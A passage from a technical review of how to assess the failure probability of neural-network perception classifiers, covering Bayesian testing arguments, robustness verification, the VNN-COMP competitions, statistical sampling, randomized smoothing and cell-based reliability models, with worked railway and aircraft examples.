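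A simplified example shows why the confidence falls. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a network has a pfd of 1 in 100,000 and independent failures. The other 10% is split equally between two cases with a pfd just above 1 in 10,000, one with independent failures and one with λ = 1. After 22,000 correct images, the confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000 peaks at about 93%. It falls to 87% after 100,000 images and to 47% after 300,000. A network with the lower pfd has only a 5% chance of getting all 300,000 images right, while one with λ = 1 has a 99.99% chance, so a perfect record is now more likely to indicate a problem with the test than a low pfd.

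Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may be unusually easy, or that the check on the answers may be missing failures. A railway's test images, for example, might all come from a summer without low sun. If the assessor rules out such problems, there is less reason for suspicion and confidence can rise again.

The model is still crude for video because it links each demand only to the one before, so it can't represent glare that returns every winter. The theorem covers only tests without a failure. The analysis also needs a complete prior for the pfd, which conservative Bayesian inference was meant to avoid. Salako and Zhao mention preliminary results in which confidence falls much less severely if the assessor gives some probability to a pfd of exactly zero, but an assessor can seldom justify that belief for a perception network.

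### When road conditions vary

*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) criticizes the whole approach. It comes from City, University of London, where several of the method's developers also work. Popov objects to describing a car's safety by a single unknown accident rate, as if every mile were alike. He gives each road condition its own unknown rate and treats the share of miles in each condition as unknown. In his invented example, five cars drive 500 miles in total without an accident, and the assessor updates both the rates and the shares.

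| Road condition | Expected share of miles, before | Expected share of miles, after | Expected accidents per 1,000 miles, before | Expected accidents per 1,000 miles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22.8% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 22.2% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 24.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 17.7% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 12.5% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| All | | | 2.29 | 2.45 |

The expected rate falls in every condition, but the overall rate rises because the cars spent more time than expected in the most dangerous condition. Confidence that the overall rate is below 3 per 1,000 miles falls from 82% to 76%. With the same starting beliefs, a model that uses a single rate raises that confidence to 91%.

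Popov reports an even higher figure, 93%, for conservative Bayesian inference. He gets this by placing the whole 82% belief at 1 accident per 1,000 miles, although the belief only supports a rate of at most 3 per 1,000. With the true worst-case prior, the confidence would stay at 82%, which is still higher than 76%, so his point holds. He also finds the method extremely sensitive to accidents. After two accidents in 500 miles, it gives a confidence of about one in a million that the rate is at most 1 per 1,000, whereas his own model gives 2%.

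Much of the disagreement in the accident-free case arises because Popov treats the test miles as evidence of where the cars will drive in future, which changes the expected share of driving in each condition. If the developer had deliberately chosen the difficult roads, those shares would not change, and the overall accident rate in Popov's model would fall to 1.95 per 1,000 miles, close to the roughly 2.0 from a model with a single rate. His example shows that a calculation can be conservative about the prior and still be optimistic about the operational profile. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes one constant failure probability. Popov acknowledges that his own model also makes the questionable assumption that accident rates in different conditions are unrelated, when a single fault could cause accidents in several of them.

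Four years earlier, Salako and colleagues had proposed a way to handle some changes of conditions without a separate prior for each. If a test contains more of the difficult conditions than real operation does, the pfd in operation should be no higher than in the test, and an assessor can state this belief with less than 100% confidence. A railway supplier could then test on line B, where low sun is five times as common, and claim the result for line A. The argument would hold only if images in each kind of light were equally hard on both lines and the supplier were right about which conditions are difficult.

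## What can be established about a single input

A test shows whether the network's answer for one image is right or wrong. Other methods, including the railway supplier's proof, examine an image together with a region of near-copies around it. If the supplier's photograph consists of 196,608 numbers with 256 levels each, like the underwater robot's images, a change of up to 1% means each number can shift by up to two levels in either direction. The region then contains 5¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ images, a number with more than 137,000 digits. That is too many to test one by one, so any statement about all of them has to come from mathematics or from a sample.

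### Stable answers and correct answers

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, judge the safety of an individual decision by whether small changes to the input can alter it. A network N is locally robust at an image x, within a distance d, if:

N(y) = N(x) for every y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ d

The distance ‖y − x‖ can be the largest change to any one number in the image, as in the supplier's proof, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image in the region that gets a different answer from x is called an adversarial example, or a counterexample.

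The true label does not appear in this definition. A classifier that answers "dog" for every image is locally robust at every image and at any distance, because its answer never changes. It is also useless, and if one image in ten shows a dog, its pmi is 90%. The supplier's proof has the same gap, since it would hold equally well if the network misread the red signal as green in the photograph and in all its near-copies. Astuteness closes the gap by requiring the correct answer throughout the region, where f(x) is the true label of x:

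N(y) = f(x) for every y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ d

To get from robustness to astuteness, the supplier has to check that the network classifies the photograph correctly, which is easy, and that every image in the region has the same true label. Huang and colleagues assume the second condition and leave the user to choose a region in which it holds. It fails if the region is too large. For example, if every pixel may change by half the brightness range, any photograph can turn into the same uniform grey. The regions around a red signal and a green signal then overlap, so no network can be astute at both.

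### Proof by constraint solving

Most image networks are built from units that add up weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero. The replacement step is called a ReLU, for rectified linear unit. This invented network has two inputs, the brightness values x₁ and x₂ on a scale from 0 to 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s = h₁ − h₂

The network outputs "red" if the score s is positive and "green" otherwise. For a photograph of a red signal with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, the hidden units are 1.1 and 0.1, so the score is 1.0 and the network correctly outputs "red".

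Suppose each brightness value may change by up to 0.3. A constraint solver looks for values of x₁ and x₂ in this region that satisfy the three equations and also make s zero or negative. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the network is astute at this photograph. In this region x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so h₁ is simply x₁ + x₂. That leaves two cases for h₂:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and s = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5.
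- If x₁ > x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and s = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4.

The score is positive in both cases, so the solver has a proof.

The number of cases can double with every hidden unit whose sign is undecided. Twenty such units give about a million combinations, and 100 give about 10³⁰. Solvers can often discard many combinations at once, but no known shortcut works for every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that shows why. Its designer turned random logic formulas into networks with one hidden layer, so that finding a counterexample means finding a way to make the formula true. No known method solves all such formulas quickly.

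Huang's group made the search finite by relying on the whole-number pixel values of digital images. They then propagated the region through the network layer by layer instead of testing each image separately. Their method will find a counterexample if one exists for the chosen region and types of change, provided it has enough time and its steps are small enough that no change of class goes undetected between them.

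### Proof by propagating bounds

Computing a range for each unit is faster than considering cases. The table shows these ranges for the two-input network, with changes of up to 0.1 and 0.3.

| Quantity | Range, changes up to 0.1 | Range, changes up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| h₁ | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.7 |
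| s, from the ranges of h₁ and h₂ | 0.6 to 1.3 | −0.2 to 1.7 |
| s, true range | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

For changes of up to 0.1, the computed score stays above zero, which proves that the network is astute in the smaller region. For changes of up to 0.3, the computed range extends down to −0.2, so the result is inconclusive, although the true score never falls below 0.4. The method gets −0.2 by subtracting the largest h₂ from the smallest h₁. But h₁ is smallest when x₁ is 0.3 and h₂ is largest when x₁ is 0.9, and no image has both values. Such errors add up from layer to layer, and in a deep network the ranges can become too wide to be useful.

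Better methods keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. In the larger region, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.7, and over that range h₂ never rises above the straight line (7/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5). Substituting the line for h₂ gives:

s ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (7/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5)

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.15, at x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.2, so this bound proves what the plain ranges could not. When a linear bound is still too loose, the verifier (the program that searches for the proof) can split the problem into the two cases for h₂ and bound each one separately, a method called branch and bound. With unlimited time, this method is as conclusive as constraint solving for ReLU networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the best current verifiers use it and compute the bounds on graphics processors.

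### What current verifiers can handle

Thirteen verifiers took part in the 2026 competition, on 24 main sets of problems and six additional ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, 16 main sets and nine additional ones for the previous year. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems within the time limits, giving proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. Finding a counterexample is usually much easier than proving that none exists. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and then tried bounds without any splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs.

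The overall success rate of 94% is a poor guide to how well verifiers handle networks that process camera images, because many of the problems involve small networks or few inputs. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. One set contains image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that can vary, and the two best verifiers solved 20 of its 21 problems. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 numbers per image, but some of its 18 problems allow only one pixel to change. The two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each and classify only about 60% of their test images correctly.

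A better measure for perception is the number of ordinary test images a verifier can settle when every pixel may change. Ladner's group reports this number for six networks trained to make proofs easier. The images come from CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (somewhat larger images in 200 classes). The verifier tested 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

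| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Correct | Correct and proved stable | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

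A change of 2/255 is about 0.8% of the brightness range, slightly less than the supplier's 1%. At that size, the network with more proofs is astute at about two-thirds of the images. These images have 3,072 numbers each, compared with 196,608 in the supplier's photograph. Training for larger changes lowers accuracy substantially, from about 84% to 57% at 8/255. The unresolved cases also make networks hard to compare. The wide network has fewer proofs than the standard one at 2/255, but it could have more stable images if all its unresolved ones turned out to be stable.

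Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 verifiers returned at least one result that the organizers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, and NeuralSAT had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. Because most problems have no known answer, the organizers can refute a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample. They therefore included problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and they hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

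Rounding is another source of doubt. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer on the train rounds each result, and different software may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounded total. In the two-input example, a lowest score of 0.4 is much larger than the likely rounding error. If the lowest score were 0.00001, rounding might make the deployed network give a different answer from the one in the proof.

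### Estimating the misclassified share

Yes-or-no verification does not measure how much of a region is misclassified, as Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, point out. The network fails the test for astuteness whether it gets one image in the region wrong or half of them. Statistical methods estimate that share. They need a probability distribution over the region, for example one in which every near-copy is equally likely, and the misclassified share is then:

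u(x) = P(N(Y) ≠ f(x)), where Y is a random image from the region

A proof can bound u(x). If the changes to the image are random noise, and a verifier proves that the network is correct throughout a region containing 99% of that noise, then u(x) is at most 1%. Fazlyab and colleagues use ellipsoids as these regions. The ellipsoid has to be much larger when less is known about the noise. For an image with 196,608 numbers, an ellipsoid containing 99% of normally distributed noise extends about 445 standard deviations from the centre. If the developer knows only the noise's mean and covariance, the ellipsoid has to extend about 4,430 standard deviations.

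The simplest statistical method is to draw n random images from the region and count the mistakes. For a small share u, the standard error of the estimate, relative to u itself, is about:

1 / √(n · u)

A relative error of 10% therefore takes 100 misclassified images on average. If one image in a million is misclassified, the developer has to draw about 100 million images. A computer that classifies 10,000 images a second would need almost three hours for one photograph and its region, and nearly ten years for 30,000 photographs.

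As with Hoeffding's inequality, a fixed margin of error doesn't help with such small shares. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a general inequality that requires 3,800,452 samples to estimate a probability to within 0.001 with 99.9% confidence, but that margin is 1,000 times as large as a share of one in a million. Its other method requires 12,510 samples without a mistake and shows only that the share is below 0.1%, with the same confidence.

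### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates a rare event by dividing it into a series of more common ones. The developer needs a score that shows how close each image is to being misclassified, such as s in the two-input network. An image with a score of 5 is safely correct, an image with a score of 0.1 is nearly wrong, and an image with a score of zero or less is wrong. With decreasing levels L₁, L₂ and so on down to Lₖ = 0, the misclassified share is:

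u = P(s ≤ L₁) × P(s ≤ L₂ | s ≤ L₁) × … × P(s ≤ 0 | s ≤ Lₖ₋₁)

If each of six factors is one in ten, their product is one in a million. The procedure starts with a random sample of images from the region and sets L₁ so that a tenth of them have scores at or below it. It discards the others, copies the remaining tenth until the sample returns to its original size, and moves each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the region or raises the score above L₁. After enough steps, the copies are spread over the part of the region where scores are at or below L₁, and the procedure repeats with the next level.

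With N images at each level, the squared relative error is about 6 × 0.9 / (0.1 × N), or 54/N, if the copies are independent. A relative error of 10% therefore requires 5,400 images per level. If each copy takes 20 steps, the network has to classify about 545,000 images in total, roughly 180 times fewer than with plain sampling.

The copies are never fully independent, so the real error is larger. More seriously, the misclassified images may form a small pocket surrounded by images with high scores. The procedure follows falling scores, so it can miss the pocket and report a share close to zero. Its result is an estimate, so a run that finds no misclassified images doesn't prove that there are none.

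### Random noise and deliberate changes

A region can contain a counterexample even when the misclassified share of the region is practically zero. Suppose a network adds up all 196,608 numbers of an image with equal weights, and each number may change by up to d. If every number changes by d in the harmful direction, the total changes by 196,608d. If the changes are instead drawn independently and uniformly between −d and d, they largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is only 256d. The worst case is 768 standard deviations from the mean.

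Suppose the network makes a mistake once the total has moved by 20 standard deviations. Random noise will move it that far in fewer than one in 10⁸⁰ images, but an attacker who can choose each change needs only 2.6% of the allowed amount. A network can therefore fail the test for astuteness and still be extremely reliable under sensor noise. The misclassified share is more relevant to a claim about natural failures. If somebody might tamper with the signal or the camera, an assessor also has to consider the worst case.

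### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a certificate for networks that are too large for a verifier, but it changes the classifier to do so. The new classifier adds random, normally distributed noise to the image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the network answers "red" with probability p, where p is more than one half, then the smoothed classifier answers "red" for every image within this distance:

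R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

A normally distributed quantity has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Nobody knows p exactly, so the developer estimates a lower limit from samples. If the network answers "red" for all 100,000 noisy copies, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and Φ⁻¹ of that limit is about 3.8. With noise of a quarter of the brightness range, R is about 0.95.

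This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Spread evenly over 196,608 numbers, a distance of 0.95 allows each to change by only 0.2% of the brightness range. To cover the supplier's 1% at every pixel, R would have to be 4.4. The noise would then need a standard deviation greater than the whole brightness range, and no network could recognize a signal in such an image.

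The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a train has to use that classifier instead of the original network to benefit from it. This requires running the network many times for each camera image and accepting some loss of accuracy from the noise.

### Which changes the region should allow

Researchers often use limits on pixel changes because they are easy to state and to compute with. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls such threat models "narrow and artificial" and notes that practical disturbances come from rain, fog or people altering the scene. It adds that formal verification often can't handle properties involving such disturbances, because those properties have no formula.

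A region can also be defined by a formula for a change such as fog. In a simple version, each brightness value x becomes (1 − t)x + 0.8t, where 0.8 is the brightness of the fog and t is its density. If t can rise to 0.3, a dark value of 0.1 becomes 0.31. A pixel region large enough to contain all these foggy images would have to let that value change by 21% of the brightness range, independently of its neighbours, which is far more than verifiers can usually handle. Nearly all the images in it would also look nothing like fog. If the verifier instead treats t as the only input and the formula as an extra first layer of the network, the region is a single line of images. The proof then covers only fog that follows the formula, which applies the same density to every pixel, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Lighting changes can be modelled in a similar way.

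When no formula is available, a second network can generate the images. One of the competition's benchmarks uses a network trained to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits. Another uses a network that generates a taxiing aircraft's camera views from its position, its heading and two numbers representing the surroundings. These regions are small enough for a verifier to handle, but a proof about generated images applies to real ones only as far as the generator is accurate.

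Changes of viewpoint are harder still. A benchmark on recognizing indoor objects uses a detailed three-dimensional model of the room to compute how far each pixel can vary as the camera moves. Each region typically covers a hundredth of a millimetre of movement in either direction, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. Covering one metre of movement would take about 50,000 such regions end to end. A train travelling at 20 metres a second crosses one in a millionth of a second.

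In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid pixel regions by analysing only the last few layers of an Audi network that suggests where a car should drive next. They trained a small extra network to recognize, from the values in those layers, whether the road bends right. They then proved that the main network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it never suggests going straight. The proof assumes that the small network is always right and that the values inside the main network stay within the range seen in training. A monitor has to check the second assumption while the car is driving. For some properties, such as traffic in the next lane, the small network did little better than guessing.

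### Networks that can be checked at every input

These difficulties largely disappear when a network has only a few inputs. The competition's oldest aircraft problems concern collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Early verifiers took from seconds to days on each problem, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

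The lookup-table approach of Christensen and colleagues, which they call a Safety Net, doesn't need a verifier because a computer can check every possible input. Their horizontal system uses 40 networks, each with three input variables. The distance to the other aircraft takes 32 values, and its bearing and heading take 41 each, so each network has 53,792 possible inputs. The vertical system has nine networks with 4,053,465 possible inputs each.

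| System | Inputs checked, all networks | Network correct | Size of networks | Size of correction table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The two percentages affect the size of the correction table, but not the correctness of the combined system. The guarantee applies only to the grid points. In flight, the system rounds the aircraft's position to the nearest grid point, and the advice that is right there may be wrong at the actual position. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version of the method that used a verifier to check whole boxes between grid values, but only for a much smaller system. The simplified tables also leave out most of the real system's range. At a similar spacing, the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion inputs per network.

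A computer can test a billion inputs, but even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with only two brightness levels per colour channel has more than 10⁹²⁴ possible versions. The correct labels for these images are also missing, because they depend on what a person would see in each one.

### What one result allows an assessor to conclude

The conclusion depends on the method, and each method has its own conditions.

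| Result for one image | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of stability, with the correct answer at the image | The network is right on every image in the region | The verifier is correct, the whole region has one true label, and rounding in service doesn't change the answer |
| Counterexample | The network is wrong on at least one image in the region | That image has the same true label |
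| No decision within the time limit | Nothing about the rest of the region | None |
| Misclassified share from sampling | The share is below a stated limit, with a stated confidence | The noise in the samples matches the noise of interest |
| Smoothing certificate | The smoothed classifier gives one answer within the radius, with a stated confidence | The system uses the smoothed classifier |

None of these conclusions gives the probability that the next camera image will fall in the region. For the supplier's photograph, that probability can be tiny even if the train stops in exactly the same place and light. Suppose sensor noise changes each of the image's 196,608 numbers independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2% of the brightness range. A new photograph then has about an 89% chance of being within 1% of that range of the old one at every pixel. If the standard deviation is 0.5%,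 each number still has a 95% chance of being within the limit, but the chance that all of them are is less than 1 in 10³⁹⁰⁰.

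## From many single-input results to one failure probability

To predict how often a classifier will be wrong, an assessor needs two numbers for each region of possible inputs: the chance that the next input falls there, and the share of those inputs that the network misclassifies. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues proposed a model that multiplies the two numbers for each region and adds the products. Dong and colleagues extended the model to camera images and applied it to robots.

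### Adding up the cells

The model divides all possible inputs into cells, which are small regions that don't overlap and have one correct label each. Let Opᵢ be the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and uᵢ the share of the cell's inputs that the network misclassifies, with common inputs counting for more than rare ones. Sorting the terms in the definition of the pmi by cell gives:

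pmi = Σₓ Op(x) · I(x) = Σᵢ Opᵢ · uᵢ

This equation is exact because it only regroups a sum. Dong and colleagues call uᵢ the cell's unastuteness because it measures how far the network is from being right everywhere in it. An invented example with three cells shows how the sum works.

| Cell | Probability that the next input falls there | Misclassified share | Contribution to pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
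| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0100 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0132 |

The pmi is 0.0132, or about one error in 76 inputs. Cell C receives only one input in 20 but accounts for three-quarters of the errors. The plain average of the three shares, which Dong's group calls the average cell unastuteness, is 0.070. This is more than five times the pmi because it gives cell C the same weight as cell A. The two measures agree when all cells are equally likely.

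In practice nobody knows Opᵢ or uᵢ, so the model uses estimates of them. The assessor divides the input space into cells, estimates how likely each cell is, estimates the misclassified share of each cell, and combines the results. Each of these four steps adds assumptions to the exact equation. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the steps on the Siemens Mobility exercise, in which a network classifies points in a unit square.

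### Cells with a single correct label

A cell needs to be small enough that all its inputs have the same correct label. Zhao and colleagues chose the size using an earlier finding that, in image collections, images from different classes are never very close together. They write the smallest distance between two classes as 2r, where the distance between two inputs is the largest difference between their corresponding numbers. In the collections studied, r was usually three to seven times the size of the regions that robustness researchers test. For the square, they estimated r at 0.004013 and chose cells 0.004 wide, which gave 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.

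This assumes that the collected data show the true distance between the classes. But the closest pair in a sample can't be closer than the closest pair that could ever occur, so any sampling error makes r too large. Suppose that in clear air, the lamp pixels in photographs of red and green signals differ by at least 60% of the brightness range. Fog that removes 95% of the contrast would reduce this difference to 3%, so a supplier who estimated r from clear-weather photographs could choose cells 20 times too wide.

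The data used to set the cell size can't reveal the mistake either, because the cells are narrower than the gap between any two collected points with different labels. If later data show two labels in one cell, the model cautiously counts the whole cell as misclassified.

Dong and colleagues believe that some separation exists in every real classification task whose inputs have a physical meaning. They say r is hard to estimate, and suggest updating it as new labelled data arrive and redrawing the cells when it changes. This helps if the classes are separate. If two classes meet along a line, r is zero and no cell size is small enough. A straight line across the square passes through about 250 cells, or 0.4% of the total. With evenly spread inputs, counting all of those cells as misclassified would add as much as 0.4 percentage points to the pmi, nearly as much as the 0.49% that the model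 estimated for this exercise.

### Estimating how often each cell occurs

Zhao and colleagues estimated the operational profile by kernel density estimation, which replaces each observed input with a smooth bump and adds up the bumps. For inputs that consist of a single number, the formula is:

estimated density at x = (1 / nh) · Σⱼ K((x − Xⱼ) / h)

Here X₁ to Xₙ are the observed inputs, K is the shape of the bump, often a bell curve, and h is its width. The probability of a cell is roughly the density at its centre times its area, which is 0.000016 in the exercise.

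A small smoothing width h gives a jagged estimate, and a large one hides detail. The researchers chose h = 0.2, the width whose estimate best predicted data left out of the calculation. That is as wide as 50 cells, so the estimate can't show anything much finer. If the real profile had a cluster of inputs with a standard deviation of 0.02, the smoothing would make its peak about 100 times too low, which matters if the network does badly inside the cluster.

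The data must also come from the operational profile. Balanced training data do not, but Dong and colleagues reply that developers can correct them first, for example by giving some inputs more weight or adding simulated ones, with help from experts and records of similar products. They consider this manageable because developers can estimate the profile without labels. A railway could therefore estimate it from all the images its trains record.

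This is an advantage, but the result is sensitive to rare and difficult cells. If cell C in the three-cell example receives 10% of inputs instead of 5%, and cell A receives 65%, the pmi rises from 0.0132 to 0.0232.

### Letting the network label empty cells

A cell that contains labelled data gets its label from that data, but most cells may contain no data. If 10,000 points fall evenly over the square, about 85% of the 62,500 cells stay empty, and about 85% of future points will land in an empty cell. For each empty cell, the model runs the network on random points from the cell and uses the most frequent answer as the correct label. This assumes that the network does better than random guessing in every cell.

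The vote can hide large errors. Suppose the true boundary between two classes is a vertical line through the middle of the square, and the network places it 0.018 too far to the right. If inputs are spread evenly, the network misclassifies a strip four and a half cells wide, and its pmi is 1.8%. In nearly every cell of the strip, the network gives the same wrong answer throughout. If such a cell is empty, the vote treats that answer as the correct label, and the cell counts as free of errors.

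If all the cells were empty, only the column containing the network's own boundary would have divided votes, and it could add at most 0.2% to the estimate, however far that boundary was from the true one. If 15% of the cells contained labelled points, the estimate would be roughly 0.44%, about a quarter of the true value.

The assumption rules out this example, since the network does worse than guessing in the strip. But in a cell only 0.004 wide, a network is usually right everywhere or wrong everywhere, so assuming that it beats guessing in each empty cell comes close to assuming that it makes almost no errors there. With more than two classes, the assumption also doesn't guarantee that the correct answer wins the vote. With ten classes, a network that is right on 20% of a cell's inputs beats guessing, but a wrong answer given on 30% of them would win the vote.

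Dong and colleagues call the assumption strong if there are regions where the network fails badly. They suggest finding such regions by other means or paying people to label more cells. Labelling would solve the problem, but it is also the main cost of ordinary testing.

Once a cell has a label, the model estimates the misclassified share by running the network on random points drawn uniformly from the cell. This took 0.04 seconds per cell, or about 42 minutes for the whole square. Uniform sampling assumes that real inputs are also spread evenly within each cell. This assumption is harmless for the square, because a smooth profile hardly changes across such a small cell.

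### Combining the estimates

If all the estimates are independent, the expected pmi is the sum of the products of their expected values. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is:

V[pmi] = Σᵢ ( E[uᵢ]² · V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² · V[uᵢ] + V[Opᵢ] · V[uᵢ] )

E stands for an expected value and V for a variance. The table adds invented standard deviations, in brackets, to the three cells.

| Cell | Probability | Misclassified share | Contribution to variance |
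|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 (0.02) | 0.001 (0.0005) | 0.12 × 10⁻⁶ |
| B | 0.25 (0.02) | 0.01 (0.002) | 0.29 × 10⁻⁶ |
| C | 0.05 (0.01) | 0.2 (0.02) | 5.04 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | | 5.45 × 10⁻⁶ |

The standard deviation of the pmi is the square root of the total, or 0.0023. If the errors follow a bell curve, the upper bound with 97.5% confidence is 0.0132 + 1.96 × 0.0023, or about 0.018. Nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often cell C occurs, so the developer would gain more from recording more unlabelled inputs than from testing the network more thoroughly inside the cells.

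The estimates can't be fully independent, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Kernel density estimation also links them, since every data point affects thousands of cells. With 62,500 cells, independent errors mostly cancel out. If the errors all went in the same direction, the standard deviation could be up to 250 times larger (the square root of 62,500).

Dong and colleagues say they assume independence largely to keep the mathematics tractable, and that the assumption is hard to justify in practice. They say other partition-based models make the same assumption, and they expect that Bayesian methods could relax it. Even a correct variance would not account for mistakes such as a wrong label for an empty cell, because those shift the estimate itself.

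### Results for points on a square

Dong's group reported results in 2022 for the Siemens exercise and two artificial data sets of the same kind, one sparse and one dense.

| Data set | Test error | Average cell unastuteness | Estimated pmi | Test error divided by pmi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens exercise | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% | 3.7 |
| Sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% | 9.7 |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% | 1.5 |

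In all three cases, the network made more errors on the test set than the model predicts. Dong and colleagues interpret the low cell averages as a sign that the networks are robust, and describe the pmi as a middle point that takes the profile into account. But if the test points come from the operational profile, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the pmi, so robustness can't explain why the model's estimate is so much lower.

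Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the test set was small. On 1,000 test points, a network with a pmi of 0.49% would make about five errors on average. The observed rate would mean 18 errors, and such a network would make 18 or more about four times in a million.

If the test set follows the profile, the test error is the better estimate for the Siemens exercise, because it doesn't depend on cell sizes, votes or a smoothed density. The vote is a likely cause of the difference, because the gap in the table is largest for the sparse data, where the most cells would be empty, and smallest for the dense data. If the test set doesn't follow the profile, the cell model could be more accurate, but only with a better source for the profile than the same data.

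The published upper bound for the Siemens exercise seems inconsistent with the paper's own formula. The paper lists an expected pmi of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899 with 97.5% confidence. The formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the expected value, which gives about 0.0088. The listed bound matches the result of adding 1.96 times the variance itself. The bounds for the other two data sets follow the same pattern, within rounding, and the accepted manuscript by Dong and colleagues contains the same formula and figures.

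Either the calculation left out the square root, or the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations, in which case the bounds are consistent with the formula. The size of the listed value makes the second more likely. If all 62,500 cells were equally likely and the network had been tested on only one random point in each, the variance from testing would be about 0.003 / 62,500, or 0.00000005, some 80 times smaller than the listed value. To make up the difference, the errors in the estimated cell probabilities would have to be several times as large as the probabilities themselves.

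The answer barely affects the comparison with testing, because even 0.0088 is less than half the test error. The published confidence bound is only 0.2% above the estimate, which is hard to take at face value when the test set suggests an error rate nearly four times as high.

### A stricter version for simple inputs

An assessor can avoid the vote by counting every empty cell as misclassified. If a verifier has also proved that the network gives the correct answer throughout each of the remaining cells, the sum reduces to the bound used earlier for intervals on a line, with the same conditions on the labels and the verifier:

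pmi ≤ P(the next input falls outside the proved cells)

The assessor can estimate the right-hand side without new labels. If 30,000 independent inputs from operation all fall inside proved cells, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the pmi is below 1 in 10,000. Ordinary testing would require labels for all 30,000 inputs, but this method requires only enough labelled inputs to fill the cells.

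This could work for a component that reads two or three sensors and has past data in nearly all the cells where new inputs will fall. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, puts the chance that the next input falls in an empty cell at roughly the share of past inputs that are alone in their cells. That share is close to 100% for camera images, so nearly every new image would fall in an empty cell.

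### Extending the model to images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. Images in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits are among the smallest in common use, with 784 pixels each. Splitting each pixel's range into two parts would give about 10²³⁶ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore changed the method for images in four ways.

Dong's group estimates the operational profile in a much smaller space, using a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a few numbers and the other rebuilds the image from them. The group used 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and fitted the kernel density to those numbers. The method assumes that they preserve whatever affects how often an image occurs and how difficult it is. In the underwater study, the rebuilt images kept the objects but blurred the background.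 If the compression also removed the glare of a low sun, the estimated profile could not show how common glare is.

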